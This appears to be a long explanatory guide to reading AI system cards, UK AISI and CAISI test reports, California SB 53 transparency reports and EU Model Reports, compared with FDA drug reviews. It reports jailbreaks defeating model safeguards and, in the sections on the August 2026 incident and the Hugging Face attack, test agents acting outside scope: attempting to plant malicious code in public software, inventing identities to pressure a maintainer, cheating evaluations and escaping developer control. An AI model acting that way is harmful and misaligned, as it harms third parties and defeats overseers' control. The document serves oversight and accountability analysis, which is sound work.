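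The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by academic researchers, scored companies on a 100-point scale. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and covered some companies for the first time.

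xAI was near the top of one study and at the bottom of the other. The main reason is probably that they asked about different things: the index covers a company's data, computing and influence on the world, much of which no system card would normally contain. A completeness score therefore means little until you have seen the checklist. It also can't show whether the tests were any good. A developer can fill in every section with weak evaluations and get a high score.

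### Common failures and how to spot them

A developer may release a model before its system card, or without one. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, despite earlier promises to publish such information. A spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April 2025 that the documents were forthcoming, but they had still not appeared a week later. When the card came out, Fortune reported that a governance expert found it meager. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

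A reader can spot a late card by comparing the model's release date with the date of the card's first version. A "last updated" date isn't enough. The Grok 4 card is marked as last updated on 20 August 2025, several weeks after xAI released the model in July, but an earlier version could have existed. The newest cards are more timely. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the day it released the models.

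The developer may also have changed the threshold since the last model. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and had reached its fourth version, numbered 3.1, by April 2026. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is two months older than version 3.1 of the framework, despite the matching numbers. Two cards that report the same level may define it differently, so it helps to compare the definitions before concluding that nothing has changed. When a rating does change, as when Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low with Claude Fable 5.1, the reason could be a different model, new evidence or a different standard.

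The tests also change between cards. OpenAI dropped two sets of prompt-injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will follow them.) Dropping the tests was reasonable, since a test that every model passes is not very informative. But readers can no longer follow those scores from earlier cards to this one, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards.

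Sometimes a conclusion depends on a test that nobody outside the developer can repeat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. It had good reason to keep them secret, because a model could have learned published results during training. OpenAI also calls the test exploratory, so little depends on it. For any private test, a reader can ask whether the developer's conclusion would hold without it. If it wouldn't, an assessment from an outside evaluator who has seen the test is more useful than further description from the developer.

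The most common failure, and probably the hardest to fix, is that the developer's staff use their own judgement to decide what the test results mean. Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2 are a good example. In one exercise, people worked with the model on set scenarios for up to 16 hours. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 believed they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for those made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

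Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed its conclusion. The objection is strong because the estimate of time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, and a reader can't tell whether another doubling would matter. Drug sponsors normally fix a trial's main outcome and statistical test before they see the results. A developer could similarly publish, before testing begins, the results that would lead it to declare a threshold reached.

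A card may also rely on an earlier card for its conclusion. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk assessment partly by noting that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves work and is often sound, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over into the second. A reader who relies on the Opus 5 card should therefore also check the June assessment of Fable 5, in the corrected version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

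## Reading a government institute's test report

UK AISI and CAISI don't sell models, so their reports are the closest thing in AI to a government scientist's review. Some are technical papers of more than 40 pages, and others are short web posts. In either kind, a score means little until the reader knows which version of the model the testers had, which safeguards were switched on, and how long they had it.

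### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute, or US AISI. Both models are now obsolete, but the reports describe the testing methods in unusual detail.

The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on Sonnet covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Their report on o1 (2024) covers the same domains except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and reported them separately, so readers can check whether the two sets of results agree.

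The institutes compared each new model with older ones that people could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with all four. If a new model does no better than one that has been on sale for months, its release probably gives an attacker little extra help.

The figures below come from US AISI and UK AISI's official summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

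| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

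One of these figures shows why it is worth reading the technical report as well as the summary. The summary reports that o1 scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges, ten points behind the best comparison model, but in the technical report US AISI and UK AISI put o1's score at 46%, level with that model.

The technical report also explains what counts as success. In the headline hacking scores for o1, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. By that measure, o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked.

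The testers made a serious effort to elicit each model's full abilities. They first ran each model on practice tasks, checked the results for technical problems that might be lowering its performance, and adjusted their prompts and software before the full run. The version of o1 they received needed more of this work because it had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. It also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes therefore made no claims about any other version of o1.

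US AISI and UK AISI tuned their testing software mainly for Claude models, which may have exaggerated Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's models. They defend this choice as cautious because they wanted to notice any jump in dangerous ability. But they also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so an attacker with more money might get more out of the model.

Both methodology sections say the testers had access for "a limited period" but don't give the number of days. The institutes warn that ordinary users, who have more time, will probably find ways to improve the model's performance that the testers missed. The Sonnet report adds that users will find better ways around the model's safeguards.

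The most worrying result was that jailbreaks often got past those safeguards. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks on Sonnet, and they worked in most cases. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards it tested. The institutes pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further defenses against misuse. They shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

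US AISI published its biology results, but UK AISI withheld its own for both models, so outside readers can't check the American results against the British ones. US AISI found that Sonnet, without extra tools, did worse than human experts in all but one category of a multiple-choice test of practical research skills. With tools, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

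The institutes say in a disclaimer near the front of both reports that readers should not take the results as an indication that a system "is safe or appropriate for release". A developer's statement that a government institute tested its model therefore does not mean that the institute judged the model safe to release. OpenAI, for example, noted in its o1 system card that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but did not include their evaluations.

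### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI's best-known model reports of 2026 are web posts about cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its test results for the model within about two weeks, while the model was still not generally available.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

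Each exercise tests a skill in isolation, so the institute also used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. The range had 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

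The 73% from 2026 can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores because UK AISI had changed both the tasks and the scoring. The 2024 tasks were easier, and a model could pass by succeeding once in ten attempts. The 2026 figure is an average over five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

UK AISI drew a narrower conclusion than the scores might suggest, because the simulated network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

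UK AISI interpreted a failure just as carefully. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the equipment, so the result is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself. Across the ranges, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

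The post ends by advising organizations that might be attacked with such a model to install security updates, control who has access, and keep logs. The institute doesn't say whether Anthropic should release the model, or to whom.

The GPT-5.5 evaluation followed on 30 April. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, unlike Mythos, according to a software developer's blog post that day (Willison, 2026). UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* calls GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI put the two models at a similar level and saw their hacking ability as partly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

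Two models with similar scores had therefore been released on very different terms. There may have been a good reason, such as stronger safeguards on GPT-5.5. If the FDA approved one of two similar drugs for general use and restricted the other, it would have to explain both decisions in its review packages. UK AISI does not decide how models are released, so it has no such decisions to explain.

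Later posts can change the meaning of an earlier report. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that trend, and that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

### The August 2026 incident report

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, describes a test that went wrong. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the models open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

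On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent had acted outside the permitted scope of the test, against real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

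The institute also gives the number of runs for each of these two models, so a reader can work out how the incidents were distributed across models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their combined runs.

The runs behind this seemingly large difference were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single line of activity by one agent. The count therefore doesn't give a reliable rate of misbehavior for Mythos 5, even under test conditions. UK AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

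The institute is open about its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and no monitor was watching the runs live. The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, even though it had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations only a week before the alert. The faulty prompts don't explain all of the rule-breaking, because in some runs the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

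The report is hard to classify as pre-release or post-release. UK AISI says the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. But *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) links to earlier coverage of a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, so some customers probably had that model in another form.

UK AISI planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator, and continued to publish its own findings. In October it described changes to its test security and examined why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

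UK AISI also tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for the same behavior. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the institute reported that in simulations the model attempted unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain (tampering with code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card had reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Both results can be true, because a model can improve overall and still get worse in one area. A reader who saw only the card's comparison would have missed this, so it's worth checking the institute's posts again a month after a release.

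### CAISI and the halt to its reports

In the United States, CAISI kept publishing after it changed its name, and several of its reports are about Chinese models. These models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained weights and anyone can run or modify the model. CAISI can therefore test the same weights as everyone else without the developer's permission. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones.

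In June 2026, Hsiao relayed a report, based on several unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

The institute nevertheless published two reports in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is 21 pages long. It rates GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In CAISI's tests, the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier.

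*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and a few days before the company's deadline for publishing the model's weights. The timing was useful because a developer can't take weights back once people have downloaded them. On the 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

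The text refers to the leading American models as a group, without naming them. It reports that four closed models had completed the simulation, and that the most capable ones had done so in six or seven of ten attempts. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is of the models' maximum ability, which is more than a paying customer would get.

The July reports make the halt harder to interpret. It may have applied only to American models at first, allowed exceptions, or taken effect late. The situation was clearer by November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

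The same story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), raised a question about the institute's independence. According to the story, officials there had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. By then the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Searching for both names may help readers find its later work.

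### The unpublished US testing framework

While CAISI was publishing fewer and fewer reports, the White House was preparing the testing framework for the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests would measure how well advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks.

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the AI framework but kept the framework secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) raises the concern that a process with so many confidential details could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. On 10 September, CBS News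 found that the framework was still unpublished.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. On 15 September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later sent a letter declining to produce key documents, despite the administration's September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

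Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers could train models to pass public test questions, and detailed results might help attackers. But the government could protect the questions and still publish the rules, such as which models qualify, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. The FDA keeps trade secrets out of its review packages, but anyone can read the law that governs its reviews. Without these rules, outsiders can't tell what it would mean for a model to have gone through the scheme.

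### How the reports compare with an FDA review

The table compares the date of each main report with the model's release.

| Model | Tester | Release | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US AISI and UK AISI | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | US AISI and UK AISI | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Announced 7 April 2026, not generally available | April 2026 |
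| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Already generally available | 30 April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Tested configurations not on sale | 4 August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |

These delays are no longer than the FDA's 27 days for the Balversa package. But unlike the FDA, the institutes can't hold a product back. They tested Sonnet and o1 before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI were free to release the models whatever the tests showed.

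Congress also passed a law in 2007 that requires the FDA to publish packages for newly approved drugs. That law does not cover CAISI, and the administration could apparently end the institute's public reports by telling it to stop. The law also forbids managers from altering a reviewer's final work, which would be a valuable protection for CAISI staff who now have to report informally to the White House.

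Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes that UK AISI gets advanced models under voluntary agreements with the developers. One advantage is that developers let the institute test their models with some filters off, which no ordinary customer can do. But if there is no report on a model, a reader can't tell whether the developer refused access, the institute had other priorities, or somebody decided not to publish.

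In the reports described here, the institutes ran new tests rather than re-analyzing the developers' data as FDA statisticians would. Even a good institute report therefore can't verify the whole system card.

These reports are also narrower in scope than an FDA review. UK AISI's posts on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 cover hacking, but not whether either model could help someone make a biological weapon.

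The lack of a recommendation matters most when the findings are bad. An FDA reviewer who found that a drug's main safety measure routinely failed would have to say whether the agency should approve the drug anyway. The two institutes reported that jailbreaks routinely defeated Sonnet's safeguards but made no recommendation. This was reasonable given how little they had tested, but it left Anthropic as the only party that had to decide whether the weakness was acceptable.

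### Whether developers act on the findings

An institute without the power to refuse approval could still make models safer if developers acted on its findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers do this.

Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that a test had revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They judged 179 findings to be significant risks.

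The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

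The 86% figure probably overstates the share of warnings that developers ignored, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Such cases are probably common, since testers often share results privately before release, as the institutes did with Sonnet and o1. OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio had found too compliant, and the change might have left no public trace if SecureBio had not described it.

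The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate, and other people might judge differently. But even if the researchers had misclassified 50 of the 154 findings, more than half of the significant findings would still lack a documented response.

The study is therefore much better evidence about accountability than about safety. An outsider usually can't find out whether a developer acted on a warning, even when it did. The Belfer Center compares this with oversight in other industries, including drugs, and concludes that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes could help. The FDA's complete response letter starts such a procedure, because the sponsor has to address each deficiency before it can get approval. For an AI model, a reader can roughly check the developer's response by searching its next system card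 for the worst finding in an institute's report.

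## Reading a California transparency report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers can meet this requirement by putting the information in a system card, so a reader may not find anything titled "transparency report". In that case the reader has to find the required parts in the card and see how much the developer wrote under each.

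### Who must publish what

A developer's duties depend on the computation used to train its models and on its revenue. California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic facts: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

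- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

The law's other duties also differ by size.

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
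| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about following the framework | No such framework required | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for violations | None in this law | Up to $1 million each |

A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model and few customers could fall below the revenue threshold. It would then have to publish only the seven basic facts, which include nothing about test results. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed.

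The computing threshold is harder for outsiders to check because the report does not have to include the amount of computing power used. If a model has no report, a reader often can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. The threshold also excludes models trained with less computation, however dangerous they are. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions by 1 January 2027.

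### When a report is due

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count if the main purpose is evaluation. A release to a few selected customers appears to count, since the definition has no minimum number of users.

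The developer has more discretion over whether to report on an update. Its framework must describe how the developer decides that a change is large enough to require a new report. A reader who finds no report for an updated model can check that rule before concluding that the developer broke the law.

A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't use a records request to get these summaries or the incident reports sent to the same office. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

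### How thin a report can be

The law does not specify which tests a developer must run, how strong the evidence must be or how long the summaries must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

A large developer could publish the seven basic facts and then state, in four more sentences, that it assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, that no result reached a threshold, that an outside firm ran some of the tests, and that a safety committee reviewed the results before release. The law does not clearly rule out this report, although a court might expect more from a "summary". If the developer had used no outside evaluators, it could simply say so.

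The reader of such a report would not know what the tests were, how the model scored or who the outside firm was. The developer's framework is the first place to look for more, because the law only requires a summary of the assessments carried out under it. If the framework doesn't require a test for some danger, the report can omit that danger and still be complete. The framework is also worth checking again a month after the release. A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a report could rely on a rule that is not yet public.

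### What the law added to earlier practice

SB 53 requires only summaries, and the 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic go far beyond that. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to the minimum because the full results are in a separate safety report. A short card like that could satisfy the law on its own, but a reader needs both documents to judge the evidence.

The law probably explains little of the detail in the fuller cards, since Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus was already detailed in 2025. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. It was more concerned that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

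The law probably matters most where reports are late or missing, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in 2025. Today, a large developer would risk a penalty for releasing a model above the computing threshold without a report. OpenAI justified the lack of a GPT-4.1 report by its own opinion of how advanced the model was, but a company's opinion no longer decides whether it must publish one.

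The law also made the frameworks binding. Before 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked embarrassment, but now a large developer can face a penalty.

### False statements and penalties

The ban on false or misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer states about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as the transparency report. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that carefully tests a model but reaches the wrong conclusion has therefore probably not broken the law.

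Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on how severe the violation is. The maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

These rules may also encourage vagueness, because a report with few specific claims has little in it that could prove false, and a loosely worded framework is hard to violate.

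An early complaint arose from this problem of wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

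OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI was therefore explaining its own rule in the same report that covered its compliance. It may have always intended that interpretation. Even so, readers should be cautious when a report relies on an interpretation that the framework doesn't give, especially if the model would fail on a plainer reading.

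### The Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a larger gap. OpenAI was still testing the models and had not deployed them, so it owed no transparency report on them. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California also found the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's broader 2024 bill.

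OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

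In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in its caption, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

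The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off while it trains and experiments. If so, even an accurate account of a released model's safeguards in a transparency report would give readers no information about the risk from the versions inside the company.

### Two assessments of the law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the most favorable account of SB 53, describing it as a way to produce evidence. Governments know too little to write good detailed rules for AI, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

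The study treats the law as a first step. It is meant to guide California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how the state should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. One writer went to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and an adviser to the study joined OpenAI.

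So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking their reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or demand the data behind a transparency report. Employees can report violations and the Attorney General can sue, but neither is a routine check like the FDA's review of a sponsor's trial data.

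Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* is harsher. It rates the law against ten principles of AI governance and finds partial alignment on three (security, transparency and cooperation), vague alignment on five, and none on data stewardship or explainability. Some of the low scores reflect how broad the principles are. Data stewardship, for instance, includes intellectual property rights in training data, which the law was never meant to address.

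The analysis also says the law only requires developers to disclose their intentions. This understates the law, because large developers must also summarize their results and follow their frameworks. But its criticism on accountability is sound, because the law does not require an independent audit. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for such audits starting in 2030.

California has since returned to the idea with two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognized framework for AI auditing that includes independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that legislators were still learning about the pitfalls of such audits in October. If a future transparency report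 comes with an audit, the reader should check whether the auditor examined the test data or only confirmed that the developer followed its own procedures.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Comparison with an FDA summary review

SB 53 requires only a small part of what Congress requires in an FDA summary review.

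| Required in an FDA summary review | Required in a California transparency report |
|---|---|
| Conclusions of every discipline | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, from large developers only |
| Critical issues | No |
| Disagreements, and how the team resolved them | No |
| Recommended action | No |
| Explanation of any nonconcurrence | No |

The intended uses and restrictions in a California report resemble a drug's label more than a review. The statement about outside evaluators has no real counterpart in a summary review, because the FDA is the outside reviewer.

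The law comes closest to requiring reasons for a release when it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards in deciding whether to deploy a model. The transparency report doesn't have to explain how that review went for a particular model, except perhaps briefly among the "other steps". If half of a company's biologists thought a model had crossed a threshold and management sided with the other half, the company could report only management's conclusion and probably still comply, unless the omission made the report misleading. It could also describe the dispute, since the law encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum.

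## Reading a report made under the EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice send the EU AI Office a Model Report, which they don't have to publish in full. Knowing what the report contains still helps readers judge how much evidence the AI Office has, and gives them a good checklist for the same model's system card.

### The code's legal standing

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds the act relatively vague about how to do this, and the EU code of practice describes one way. The code, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance with the act. A company that doesn't sign has to show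 compliance in some other way, with less legal certainty. But following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the objectives of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

The safety and security chapter, which requires developers to write Model Reports, applies only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a statement by the chairs, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

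The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list either. Companies that offer such models in the EU without signing must still comply with the act, but they have not promised to write a Model Report.

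Developers have had to comply with the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is far more than California's $1 million.

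### What a Model Report contains

The chapter sets out the contents in five measures, followed by two on updates and delivery.

| Measure | Subject | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model | Describe its design, training, abilities, tendencies, uses and versions; give the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) |
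| 7.2 | Reasons for proceeding | Justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin; name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail; explain how the company made the decision |
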